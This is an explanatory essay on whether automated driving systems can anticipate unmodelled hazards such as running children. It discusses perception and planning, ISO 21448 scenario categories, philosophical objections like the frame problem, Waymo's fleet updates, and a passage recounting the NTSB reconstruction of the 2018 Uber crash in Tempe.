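# Can an automated driving system be improved to anticipate hazards it does not yet model, such as running children?

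## How a driving system models hazards, and what is in dispute

A driver who sees a ball roll out between two parked cars will usually slow down before any child appears. An automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver under stated conditions, has to handle the same situation. Its developers can program or train it to respond to balls and children. People disagree about whether developers can also prepare it for hazards they have not thought of yet, and the answer depends a good deal on what it means for a machine to anticipate something.

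Hazard anticipation in people is easy to underrate because it looks like ordinary caution. In Safe Driving for Life's *How to read the road for hidden dangers* (2021), an advice page for learners, a driving examiner recalls an example from his time as an instructor. He was teaching a pupil on a housing estate when a ball bounced across the road from a garden. He warned that a child would probably follow, and a boy did, which didn't surprise the pupil. The instructor then predicted that the boy would run back, and the pupil was amazed when the boy sprinted in front of the car again. The instructor credited his prediction not to special foresight but to a list of "things that will probably happen", which had grown over years of driving and, unlike his pupil's, included the child's return.

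Psychologists divide hazard anticipation into stages. Kerautret, Dabic and Navarro (2023), in *Exploring hazard anticipation and stress while driving*, use four: the driver detects a hazard or a cue to one, recognizes that the situation could become dangerous, selects a response and carries it out. They put 36 drivers in a simulator where an oncoming car appeared in the driver's own lane, sometimes after a warning message on a phone. When warned, drivers slowed before the car came into view. A phone message is a much plainer cue than a ball rolling into the road, and reading subtler cues takes experience. *Hazard Perception, Presence, and Simulation Sickness* builds on earlier research in which experienced drivers outperformed novices most clearly when the hazard was hidden but a visible cue signaled it.

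To do the same, a machine must detect the ball, a small object that is harmless in itself. It must associate balls with children strongly enough to change its prediction of the next few seconds. It must also slow down for a child its sensors have not detected, including the many times when no child appears. In *Self driving cars and the child-ball problem*, the risk researcher John Adams quotes a 2012 judgement that artificial intelligence could not yet infer from a ball that a child might follow. Adams thought progress had already made that judgement out of date. In his view, anticipating the child was easy, but programming the car's response was tricky.

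### From sensors to steering

Under the UN rules on driver assistance, which EUR-Lex publishes as part of EU law, an ADS differs from driver assistance in that it can manage every driving situation "reasonably expected" within its operational design domain without further input from the driver. The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the developer intends the system to drive. A child chasing a ball on a residential street is surely to be expected, but the phrase gives very little guidance on stranger events. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for these systems in June 2026, and that they require the systems to drive at least as well as a competent human.

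A driving system starts by sensing its surroundings. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the three kinds of sensor that the company's driverless taxis combine. Cameras read signs and colours, lidar measures shapes and distances with laser light, and radar tracks speed and works through rain, fog and dust. Detection software finds the separate objects in this data and estimates each one's position and size. Classification then gives each object a type, such as van, cyclist, adult or child. The type matters for the next step because a four-year-old child does not move like a parked van.

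The prediction part of the system estimates what other road users will do in the next few seconds, often as several possible paths with a probability for each. For a girl standing at the kerb, these might include waiting, walking across and running across.

Planning chooses the car's own path and speed. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) divides it into three stages. Path planning finds the way from origin to destination, behaviour planning picks an action such as yielding or overtaking, and motion planning works out the exact movement. Because other people's actions are uncertain, behaviour planning often relies on probabilistic models. One family of these, partially observable Markov decision processes, covers situations in which the sensors detect only part of the street's state. In a single-step version, let b(s) be the probability that the street is in state s, and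 C(a, s) the penalty for taking action a in that state. The planner picks the action with the lowest expected penalty, the sum of b(s) × C(a, s) over all the states in its model.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that a child is about to run out from behind a van, and assigns a penalty of 100,000 to hitting her and 10 to slowing down. Keeping speed then has an expected penalty of 100, compared with 10 for slowing, so the car slows. If the model's list of possible states leaves out the hidden child, keeping speed has no expected penalty, and the car keeps its speed. The arithmetic is still correct, but the planner can't weigh a harm that its model leaves out.

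Control software turns the plan into steering, acceleration and braking, and the whole cycle repeats many times a second. The conditions in which the system is designed to work are called its operational design domain. According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft UN regulation would require a manufacturer to describe the domain's geographic limits, road types, road conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting and the other road users the car will meet.

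How developers build this chain determines where the knowledge linking balls to children is stored. An engineer can write a rule that the car slows down when a ball enters the road. Such a rule is easy to read and check, but hand-written rules often adapt badly to the variety of real roads, as *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* notes. Developers can instead train separate models to detect objects and predict their movement, in which case the link exists only if the training data contain it and each part passes on what the next one needs. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that this handover can fail because a detector can score well on measures that matter little for planning, and a prediction model can produce futures that the planner cannot use. For example, a detector with no category for balls gives the prediction model nothing to work from. End-to-end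 learning trains the whole chain around the final driving behaviour. In one design, which *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes, a single network maps a camera image, some measurements and a high-level command directly to an action. The link between ball and child may then be anywhere in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, or it may be absent. Nobody can tell which by reading the weights, so developers have to test the system.

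Real systems mix these approaches. Waymo trains its main model end to end but has it produce explicit objects and road layouts along the way, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), and a separate onboard layer checks every path the model proposes. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors who rely on a single end-to-end system take on added risk, because even the largest models hallucinate and a car on the road cannot start over after an error. His claim warrants some caution because he was speaking about rivals. Hand-written planning also persists. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) replaces the learned planner entirely with complete textbook planners.

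### Four places where a hazard can be missing

A coverage gap is a situation on the road that the system does not adequately detect, predict or respond to. When a child runs into the road, the gap can be in detection, prediction, response, or the decision to let the car drive there.

Detection fails when the software does not find a child who is in view, and children are harder to find than adults. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on four datasets, and in 30 of the 32 combinations the detectors missed children significantly more often than adults. The average difference in miss rate was 20.14%. These were research detectors, so the figure does not show how often a 2026 robotaxi misses a child. The likely causes are less tied to one generation of software. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found the same bias in all 24 of the best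 methods it compared and suggests several reasons: children are small, they run, play and bend down to pick things up, and they appear less often in training images, partly because they are at school during working hours.

In other cases the software detects the child but predicts her movement wrongly. It marks a small pedestrian on the pavement and predicts that she will continue along it, but she turns and runs. The examiner's pupil made a similar error when he saw the boy but did not expect him to come back. A model trained mostly on adults will tend to predict that children will behave as adults do. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) points out that young children may not know the traffic rules and may step out carelessly when a passing car has the right of way.

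An automated car can respond wrongly even when its prediction is right. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a car approaches a row of parked vehicles and a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The car correctly follows its lane but is going too fast to brake in time. Better sensing would not help much, since the fault lies in the choice of speed.

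Parked vehicles also cause occlusion by blocking the sensors' view of what is behind them. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* observes that even a fairly small hidden area can conceal a child, which increases the number of places where one might be. A better detector cannot reveal a child who is outside the sensors' line of sight. If the system does not allow for a hidden pedestrian (a person who may be in an occluded area but has not come into view), the gap is in prediction, but if it does and still drives too fast, the gap is in the response.

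Finally, every part may work as its developers intended, but in conditions where the car should not have been driving. A developer might know that the sensors detect small pedestrians poorly in heavy rain at night, yet fail to exclude those conditions from the operational design domain. The developer can then fix the problem by excluding them, without changing the detection and prediction software. Restricting the domain is not always enough, though, because weather can change mid-trip. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that a car must also respond acceptably when an unforeseen event forces it out of its domain at short notice.

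### Known and unknown scenarios

Carmakers discuss such gaps in the terms of ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022). While an older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken sensor or a software error, ISO 21448 covers dangerous behavior that occurs without a fault, because the car's specification left something out or its technology reaches a limit. One of the standard's examples is an uncommon road sign that the system cannot process properly because the specification omits it.

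A weakness of this kind can have no effect for years until a triggering condition activates it. A triggering condition is a specific condition of a scenario that starts the system reaction leading to hazardous behaviour. A scenario is a described course of events on the road, such as a child crossing from behind a parked van. In ISO's own example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The inaccurate recognition is the weakness, and the circumstances that cause the mistake are the triggering condition. When a system misses an object, *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) counts the object itself as part of the triggering condition, together with whatever else contributed, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance. So "a child" would be an incomplete description of the condition, which might need to be "a child in a dinosaur costume, in drizzle".

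The standard sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developers know of the scenario and whether the system behaves hazardously in it. The standard's term is "hazardous", but many engineers use "unsafe". A child crossing an open street in daylight is a known scenario, and a safe one if the car reliably stops for her. If tests have shown that the car brakes late for children on scooters, that scenario is known and unsafe. The other two areas contain scenarios that nobody has described, so nobody can give an example of one. The car would handle some of them well and others badly.

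Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, describe what the standard requires in each unsafe area. Developers must change the function until known hazardous scenarios are acceptably unlikely to cause hazardous behaviour. They must also search and test for unknown hazardous scenarios, and show statistically that the remaining risk is low enough. The same paper stresses that the areas measure numbers of scenarios and do not directly measure risk. For example, a thousand unknown scenarios that each occur once a century may together pose less risk than one that occurs outside every primary school.

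An "unknown" scenario is one missing from the developers' analysis, even if any parent could have described it. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) traces unknown critical scenarios either to a factor that nobody had considered or to a new combination of familiar ones. For example, the analysis may include low sun, a stopped van, a ball and a child separately, but not all four together. Partly for this reason, ISO 21448 calls for developers to set up monitoring before release and continue it while customers use the cars, so that they can reopen the assessment if they find new hazards on the road.

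### One release and a series of releases

A fixed system is one released version of an ADS, whose code and trained weights do not change while it drives. Its map may receive updates, and it constantly takes in new sensor data. It can respond correctly to a street that is not in its training data, and it has to, because no two streets are exactly alike. But if a release misjudges a certain kind of scene, every car running that release will keep misjudging it, whereas the pupil on the housing estate could add the returning boy to his own list on the spot.

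Developers issue a series of releases, and each can include knowledge that the previous one lacked. Waymo says that an automated evaluator flags poor driving in its fleet's records. The company says it then generates better behaviour for those events, uses it as training data, tests the result in simulation, and deploys the new version only after a safety review.

Whether an ADS can learn to anticipate running children is therefore two questions. The first is whether the system can be improved across releases, which developers can test by comparing an earlier and a later release on the same scenario and checking that the change has not broken something that used to work. The second is whether a single release can anticipate a situation that differs from everything its developers specified, trained it on or tested, in a way that requires different driving. Showing improvement across releases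 does not settle the second question. Waymo promises continuous improvement but, in the same article, calls it impossible to find every edge case on the road, which is why it also searches in simulation.

Some argue that developers can always extend such a system to cover what it has missed, while others argue that this work never ends because no fixed system can anticipate the next new situation.

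## The argument that a fixed system cannot anticipate new situations, and the replies

The sceptical case comes from several writers, most of whom had larger targets than cars. Put together, it has four premises:

1. The road is open-ended. Nobody can list in advance every kind of situation that can arise on it.
2. A release contains only what its designers wrote into it and what its training data implied.
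3. So some situation that calls for different driving will fall outside any given release.
4. When developers add that situation to the next release, others remain outside.

If all four hold, no release will anticipate everything, and developers will always have to extend the system. The weakest point is the inference introduced by "so", because training data may imply far more than the examples they contain. Two of the replies start from this objection.

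### The open road

In *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks compares driving with chess to argue that the road is open-ended. Chess programs came to beat every human player largely by searching further ahead, which worked because no unexpected piece ever appears on the board. Roads have tornadoes, blizzards, tumbleweeds, plastic bags and sheets of styrofoam, and Brooks thinks the list could run to a million entries. People cope with these hazards by drawing on knowledge that has nothing to do with driving. A system without such general abilities, in his view, needs training for each hazard. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus similarly writes in *Face it, self-driving cars still haven’t earned their stripes* that more complicated domains tend to have more unanticipated outliers.

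Situations that are hard to anticipate also arise on ordinary streets. In *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars*, Brooks describes the narrow one-way streets near his home in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a single stopped vehicle blocks the road. Whether to sound the horn depends on why the vehicle has stopped. A gentle toot will often move a ride-hailing driver who is waiting for a passenger, but it is rude when someone is helping a frail person out of a car, and useless when a delivery driver is indoors collecting a signature. The reason also affects what to do next. A rubbish truck will stop again within a few yards, so it is best to take the first side street, but a delivery truck probably won't, so it makes sense to stay behind it. An engineer might treat all these cases as one scenario, "vehicle stopped ahead", and omit most of what a local driver knows about how to respond.

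The philosopher Barry Smith argues that a release is limited to its rules and data. University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) quotes him as accepting that machine learning can outperform people in confined settings with fixed rules. But he denies that this means machine learning can discover the rules behind any activity in an open environment, as he thinks human brains do every day.

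### Exceptions to exceptions

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, one of the earliest critics of artificial intelligence, gives the best reason to think that each addition leaves more to add. Dreyfus (1998), in *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98*, used a children's story about a birthday present. Janet is thinking of giving Jack a kite, but Jack already has one and would make her take it back. Any four-year-old knows that the new kite would go back. A programmer could try to supply this knowledge with a rule that people don't want two of the same thing. The rule is false for dollar bills, marbles and cookies, and those exceptions have exceptions, such as a child who already has too many marbles.

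The same thing happens with the rule that a child follows a ball. The rule is usually wrong if the ball has come over the fence of a tennis court, but right again if the court's gate is open. A programmer who adds conditions for the fence and the gate still hasn't covered the case where an adult is holding the child's hand. Dreyfus rejected the principle that getting from simple cases to complex ones is only a matter of doing more of the same, according to a review of his work in The New York Review of Books.

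Dreyfus accepted that a machine could derive endlessly many facts from a finite stock of facts and rules. His harder objection concerned how it would find the relevant ones. In an example he took from the philosopher Charles Taylor, someone betting on a horse race reads that a jockey's mother died yesterday and changes the bet. Nobody who stored the fact that grief affects people's work would have thought to label it "horse racing". A machine that checks every stored fact for relevance will never finish, but if it rules some out beforehand, it will sometimes rule out the fact that mattered.

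Philosophers discuss this difficulty as the frame problem, a name they took from a narrower puzzle in logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains the original version with an object that someone paints and then moves. Logic alone does not guarantee that the object keeps its new colour, so the programmer has to add a statement that moving an object doesn't change its colour. With M actions and N properties, the programmer may need almost M × N such statements. Logicians have more or less solved this version by finding ways to express the default that things stay as they are unless there is evidence otherwise.

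The wider version remains open. When a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, it must determine which of its many beliefs to reconsider. The cup has moved and the teapot hasn't, but a spoon resting in the cup would have moved too. The robot could use the context to pick out the relevant beliefs, but it would first have to recognize the context by its relevant features, and Dreyfus thought this led to a regress. *Cognition in Context* (Wheeler, 2008) defines the problem as explaining how a system can be sensitive to relevance that depends on context. For example, the music of an ice-cream van may be the most important fact for the next few seconds on a residential street, but it hardly matters on a motorway.

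How much of this applies to a car is debatable. In *Frame Problem*, the philosopher Lormand (1998) considers many of the objections now called the frame problem only superficially related to the original. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also grants that the philosophical objections don't apply to engineers who only want better and more useful programs, not human-level intelligence. An ADS is a program of that kind. But if Brooks is right that driving sometimes requires general human knowledge, the objections still partly apply.

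### Streets that nobody can fully model

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, offer a broader reason why every release must leave something out. They argue that artificial general intelligence, a machine that equals or exceeds human intelligence, is impossible. Human intelligence, they argue, is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system, and nobody can model such a system mathematically in a form a computer could run.

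The argument also applies to the world around the brain. In a review of the book, Simon (2023) lists seven features that make a system fully complex in the book's sense. They include chaos, in which small initial differences can grow into large ones, and context-dependence, in which the boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps changing. On his reading, the book argues that general intelligence would require adequate models of fully complex systems, either in the brain or in the environment, and that such models are impossible. A street full of pedestrians seems to be a fully complex system, since each pedestrian has a brain.

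Reviewers have disputed the impossibility claim on three grounds. Simon points out that scientists can't exactly solve even the motion of three bodies under gravity, so they use approximations. He calls it extremely ambitious to claim that suitable approximations can never exist. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, thinks the book shows only that the task is impossible in practice with current mathematics, not that it is logically impossible. Saba, in *AI without Fear*, adds that people can build things they can't model, such as a program that rewrites its own behaviour as it runs.

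A more basic limitation of the argument is that a driving planner needs only a rough estimate of where a child could be in the next few seconds, not a model of her brain. A four-year-old's running speed limits how far she can get in that time, and chaos affects short forecasts much less than long ones. Landgrebe and Smith therefore give good support to the modest claim that no model of a street is complete, but they would need a separate argument to show that what the model leaves out will often get someone hurt.

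### Eight years of predictions

Brooks has tested his own view publicly by publishing dated predictions about self-driving cars on 1 January 2018 and reviewing them every year since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) also examines twenty optimistic forecasts by industry executives. By his count, none of the eighteen that had fallen due by the end of 2025 had come true.

He had predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, but by January 2025 he was conceding that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like one. He does not consider this a plain miss, because the cars rely on remote assistance, in which a human at a distance gives advice but does not steer the vehicle. That distinction is reasonable, though it may matter less to passengers.

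*House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks's latest review, from mid-2026, declares another of his forecasts already safe, that driverless taxis would not operate in fifty of the largest US cities before 2028. He now counts services that use remote assistance. Waymo had five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would need to grow fivefold in 2027 to reach fifty. He also mentions that Waymo pulled back from freeway driving in May 2026 after several safety incidents.

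Slow expansion is weak evidence that fixed systems can't anticipate new situations, since money, permits and the supply of vehicles also limit it. Calls to remote helpers are better evidence, because a car usually calls when its current software can't handle a situation by itself. Brooks reports a belief that the cars call every few miles, but the companies do not publicize the figure.

### A general rule can cover cases nobody listed

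A system does not need the exact scenario if it has a more general one. The rule "something may enter the car's path" covers a child, a dog, a ball and a runaway pram, even if no engineer listed the pram. Because one rule can cover unlimited cases, a fixed release with limited contents does not have to leave some situations uncovered, at least among the hazards that the rule picks out. Running children are among these hazards, since the car can brake for a moving object on a collision course without identifying it as a child or determining why she is running.

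Things that might enter the path but haven't yet are difficult to handle. With the previous section's invented penalties, 100,000 for hitting a child and 10 for slowing down, a car that can prevent a collision by slowing should do so whenever the probability of one exceeds 10 ÷ 100,000, or 1 in 10,000. Suppose the planner models only a generic "something" that might come out from behind a parked vehicle, and assigns the same 1 in 5,000 chance to every parked vehicle. The car will then slow for all of them, everywhere in the city. Passengers will switch to other taxis, and the drivers behind may react dangerously.

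A planner can avoid this by assigning different probabilities to different places, higher for a van outside a primary school at home time and lower for a van on an industrial estate at midnight. But that requires knowledge about schools, vans and the time of day, the kind of detail the general rule was supposed to make unnecessary. Choosing a response also requires specific knowledge, because a plastic bag and a toddler are both "something", and braking hard for the bag on a fast road could cause a crash. In *The Big Problem With Self-Driving Cars Is People*, published in IEEE Spectrum, Brooks asks how much self-driving cars' performance would have to be reduced for them to share streets with people who step out without a second thought.

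The car must also recognize that its rule applies. Brooks describes an incident outside his house in November 2025, when a FedEx driver was moving a nine-foot load onto the back of a truck on a steep, narrow street. The load stuck out past the truck's side. An empty Waymo came down the hill and prepared to squeeze past. Brooks walked straight at it until it backed up, and had to do the same when it tried twice more. He thinks the car had not seen the FedEx driver and could have injured the man. This is one witness's account, and the car's records might show something different. If he is right, the car applied its general rule to Brooks in the road but not to the FedEx driver behind the load.

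### Learned models reach beyond their examples

Hubert Dreyfus first criticized programs that stored knowledge as symbols and rules. His essay with his brother Stuart traces that approach back to Leibniz, who imagined an alphabet of human thoughts, and to the young Wittgenstein, who took the world to consist of independent facts. A trained driving model does not store knowledge as symbols and rules, and it gives an output even for scenes that fall between its training examples.

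Brooks's claim that each unusual event needs separate training is too strong as a general account of learned systems, because they can interpolate between the examples they were trained on. A model trained on children who walk and children who sprint will probably cope with one who jogs. If a street scene varies in just ten ways, such as light, weather and the position of parked cars, and each can take ten values, there are ten billion combinations. No fleet has encountered more than a small fraction of them, yet driverless cars complete ordinary journeys every day, which they could rarely do if every combination needed its own training. Brooks's claim may still hold for events that have little in common with anything in the data.

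Extrapolation, or going beyond the range of the examples, is less dependable. The model might treat a child on an electric scooter as a fast runner, which would be a useful mistake, or as a slow motorcyclist, which could be a dangerous one. Engineers call a situation out-of-distribution when it differs statistically from the training data. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a system that has to drive in the rain after its developers collected all their data on sunny days. Rain changes how children appear in the camera images.

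The frame problem looks different for such models because training, rather than a supplied list of relevant facts, determines which features of a scene affect the output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the problem gets much of its force from the assumption that thinking is computation over sentence-like representations, though some philosophers argue that it arises for neural networks as well. They may be right, because training can only teach a model that a feature matters if the feature made a difference in the examples. If no child in the data ever followed the music of an ice-cream van, the model won't have learned that the music matters, even if the car has microphones. How far current driving models generalize has to be measured, because a philosophical argument can't settle it.

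### The next release can learn what this one missed

When developers discover a correction from one incident, they can apply it to every car in the fleet with the next release, whereas a human driver's lesson usually changes only that driver's behavior.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 illustrates this. Waymo had foreseen dark traffic signals and programmed its cars to treat them as four-way stops. The cars also sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm the choice. According to the company's statement, which Brooks reproduces, the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but many requests arrived at once, the answers came late and waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service in the area. Three days later it said it was sending out an update that gives the cars information about power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively.

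Each dark traffic signal was a familiar scenario, but the system did not cover about a thousand cars meeting them at the same time, a gap no single car could have noticed. Waymo found the gap and announced a change within days, without building a machine with general intelligence. This counts against Brooks's third law, that fixes for rare cases are "AI-complete", meaning roughly that each fix needs a more powerful AI than the one it would produce. Brooks, however, thinks Waymo was removing a safety check that it should have outgrown before deploying at that scale.

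Brooks reports that Waymo cars caused another traffic jam after the update, on 4 July 2026, when crowds came to see the fireworks in San Francisco. It lasted several hours and stretched across the north side of the city. He gives no technical cause, so it is unclear whether this jam had much in common with the earlier one. Still, one would expect new jams in new circumstances if fixing one gap leaves others.

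The more serious limitation is that somebody has to encounter a failure before developers can correct it. If the failure causes a traffic jam, drivers are delayed and angry, but if the system misjudges a child, the child may be hurt. Developers can reduce this problem by studying near misses and by looking for failures in simulation, although simulation only finds failures in situations that it can produce. A series of releases can therefore improve without limit while each improvement still depends on an event that the previous release handled badly. An update can also introduce a regression, which is a failure in something that the system used to do correctly.

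### A car can slow down without understanding

Anticipation matters less if a car can be safe without it. Drivers who see something baffling usually slow down and, if necessary, stop. An ADS can do the same whenever its sensors detect something it can't classify or its prediction becomes very uncertain. It can respond this way to a child in a cardboard robot costume without identifying the child, as long as it detects an object and registers that it can't predict what the object will do.

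This is a strong reply on a residential street, where speeds are low and a stopped car rarely hurts anyone. It makes a gap in the system's knowledge less likely to lead to an injury, a link the sceptical argument barely addresses. But the default only helps if something triggers it, and the most dangerous unknown situations are the ones that resemble known ones. If the software mistakes a crouching child for a bin bag, it detects nothing unusual about the scene, so it does not trigger the default.

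Stopping also causes problems, which grow as more cars stop. Waymo's confirmation checks were a cautious default, and the company said they had worked in smaller outages, but in the large one they helped block junctions. Brooks had described a smaller version of the problem in *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars*. He turned out of his garage onto a one-way street and found the road at the end closed for construction, with a small "No Entry" sign. The only strictly legal choice was to stop there. He instead drove the wrong way down a one-way street, and he wondered what a succession of empty cars would do at the same corner. If each one waits, they pile up and can endanger people by blocking an ambulance, even without a collision.

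Remote assistance is meant to help when a car is too cautious to proceed, and most of the time it may well work. It depends on requests arriving at different times. A company can hire enough people for a normal day, but an earthquake, a blackout or a big public event makes many cars request help at once, possibly over a mobile network that has also failed. The cars then lack the human support that their cautious default relies on, in the kind of situation that nobody planned for.

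### Human drivers fail in new situations too

Sceptics often compare cars with an ideal driver who always works out what is going on. Brooks says that any human would have understood the scene with the FedEx truck and turned around. Most probably would, but people also drive into floodwater, panic in skids and fail to expect the second child. People get licences even though none of them can anticipate every new situation, so driving does not require that ability.

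The same exchange took place in the debate over the frame problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the computer scientist Drew McDermott pointed out that people often fail to foresee the consequences of their actions even when they have all the information they need. Rational agents with limited time have to stop thinking at some point, and sometimes they stop too early. The philosopher Jerry Fodor answered that this doesn't explain how to choose when to stop. Human fallibility may excuse a machine for ignoring some facts, but it doesn't explain how the machine should choose which ones to ignore.

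Fodor's answer also applies to driving. Human error shows that perfect anticipation is the wrong standard, but not that a given ADS fails as rarely as people do, or in the same places. A system could have far fewer crashes than human drivers overall and still be worse with children, if it never gets drunk or sleepy but often misjudges small pedestrians. Its errors also repeat across the fleet, whereas a thousand human drivers who meet the same odd scene will react in many different ways, and most will cope. The comparison with people therefore gives developers a fair target, but they still have to show with data that their system meets it.

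### "Never complete" and "never good enough"

Most people who build these systems could accept that no release will ever cover every situation. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* calls edge cases a problem that will never go away, and Waymo says that nobody can find them all on the road. People disagree about whether this also means that no release can be safe enough to use.

The fact that an automated driving system will never be complete does not mean it will never be good enough. Incompleteness means that every release misses at least one situation. Whether a release is good enough depends on its total risk, which is the sum of each missing situation's frequency multiplied by the harm the car would cause in it. A release is unacceptable only if this total exceeds the level of risk society tolerates. The total can keep shrinking even if every release misses something. If each release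 halved the remaining risk, less than a thousandth of the original risk would be left after ten releases, though it would never reach zero.

Real progress may be much slower, especially if the distribution of hazards has a heavy tail, in which rare kinds of event are so numerous that together they account for much of the total danger. The sceptic can fairly say that nobody knows in advance how much danger these rare events add up to, and that ten years of fixing common problems may leave most of the danger in place. That is a good argument, but it depends on the amount of danger, and the fact that new kinds of situation will always arise is not enough reason to expect that amount to be large.

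Nautilus' *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* describes an "engineering strategy" that begins with the most common cases, adds more and stops when the system appears to handle, say, 99.9 percent of them. For a car, that percentage would be a poor criterion for stopping, because it would be the same whether the remaining 0.1 percent consisted of odd parking arrangements or running children. A sensible threshold has to account for the harm that unhandled cases could cause. It also has to account for usefulness, since a car that never drives causes no accidents.

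In *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars*, Brooks expected driverless cars to arrive, and human driving probably to disappear, within the lifetimes of many of his readers, but he objected to the timetable. In 2026 he still thinks Waymo could succeed, and that the rate of human intervention will decide whether the business is profitable. In the *Three Laws* he advises limiting where AI systems operate, which for a car means a narrower operational design domain. That can keep a car away from blizzards and perhaps freeways, but it does little to keep it away from children, who live on most of the streets where people want a taxi.

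## Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian where the software expected none

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a human operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. Hers was the first recorded pedestrian death involving a self-driving car. She was crossing away from a crosswalk, as people do in every city every day, which is a more ordinary hazard than the tumbleweeds and sheets of styrofoam that sceptics tend to list.

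The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the road was dry and lit by streetlights, and nothing blocked the view of Herzberg. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own experimental ADS. It had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and approached her at 45 mph, the speed limit.

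### Why the software gave her no goal of crossing

Uber's software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its goal and its tracking history. The goal was whatever objects of that class usually do in that place, so a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally have the goal of continuing along the lane. The tracking history was the positions where the software had already detected the object.

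The software assigned no goal to objects in the "other" class and treated them as stationary. It also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, because the designers had not included jaywalking as a possible goal. The software could still predict that such a pedestrian would cross, but only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian long enough to project her path from her movement.

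The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. The NTSB at one point attributes this to the missing crosswalk, but where it describes the design, it connects crosswalks only with goals, and elsewhere it says that identifying objects is difficult for any ADS. Part of the reason may be that a person pushing a bicycle has the outline of neither an ordinary pedestrian nor a cyclist.

The software also discarded an object's tracking history whenever the object's class changed, so it treated Herzberg as newly detected each time it relabeled her.

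### The last six seconds

Radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead of the car. The software's labels and predictions then changed as follows.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the left lane and stationary |
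| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time. Until 1.2 seconds before impact, the software treated her as stationary whenever its label for her changed. Whenever a vehicle or bicycle label lasted for a moment, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, roughly at right angles to her real course. The final change, to bicycle, was the only one at which it immediately assigned her a goal and placed her in the car's lane. Her earlier positions would have shown something moving from the median towards that lane, but the software had discarded them.

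About 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian on the right. By 1.2 seconds before impact, that was no longer possible, and the software classified the situation as an emergency.

Uber had built in a delay for this situation, called "action suppression", because its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. If avoiding a collision required decelerating at more than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g), or changing the deceleration very abruptly, the software held back the brakes for one second. During that second it checked the hazard again and looked for another path, and the operator could take over, although the car gave her no alert.

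When the second ended, the car would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision without exceeding its braking limits. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gradually, because the designers did not let it brake hard merely to soften an impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Even without the delay, the car would have braked weakly. The software could increase deceleration by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum but had only 1.2 seconds before impact. The delay alone could determine whether a car hits a running child, who at 4 metres per second crosses one of that road's through lanes in about a second. The NTSB's examples of emergencies that call for more than gradual changes include a hidden pedestrian who darts out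 in front of the car.

### The operator and the company

An attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash. The NTSB estimates that such an operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. The car's operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again with about one second left. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

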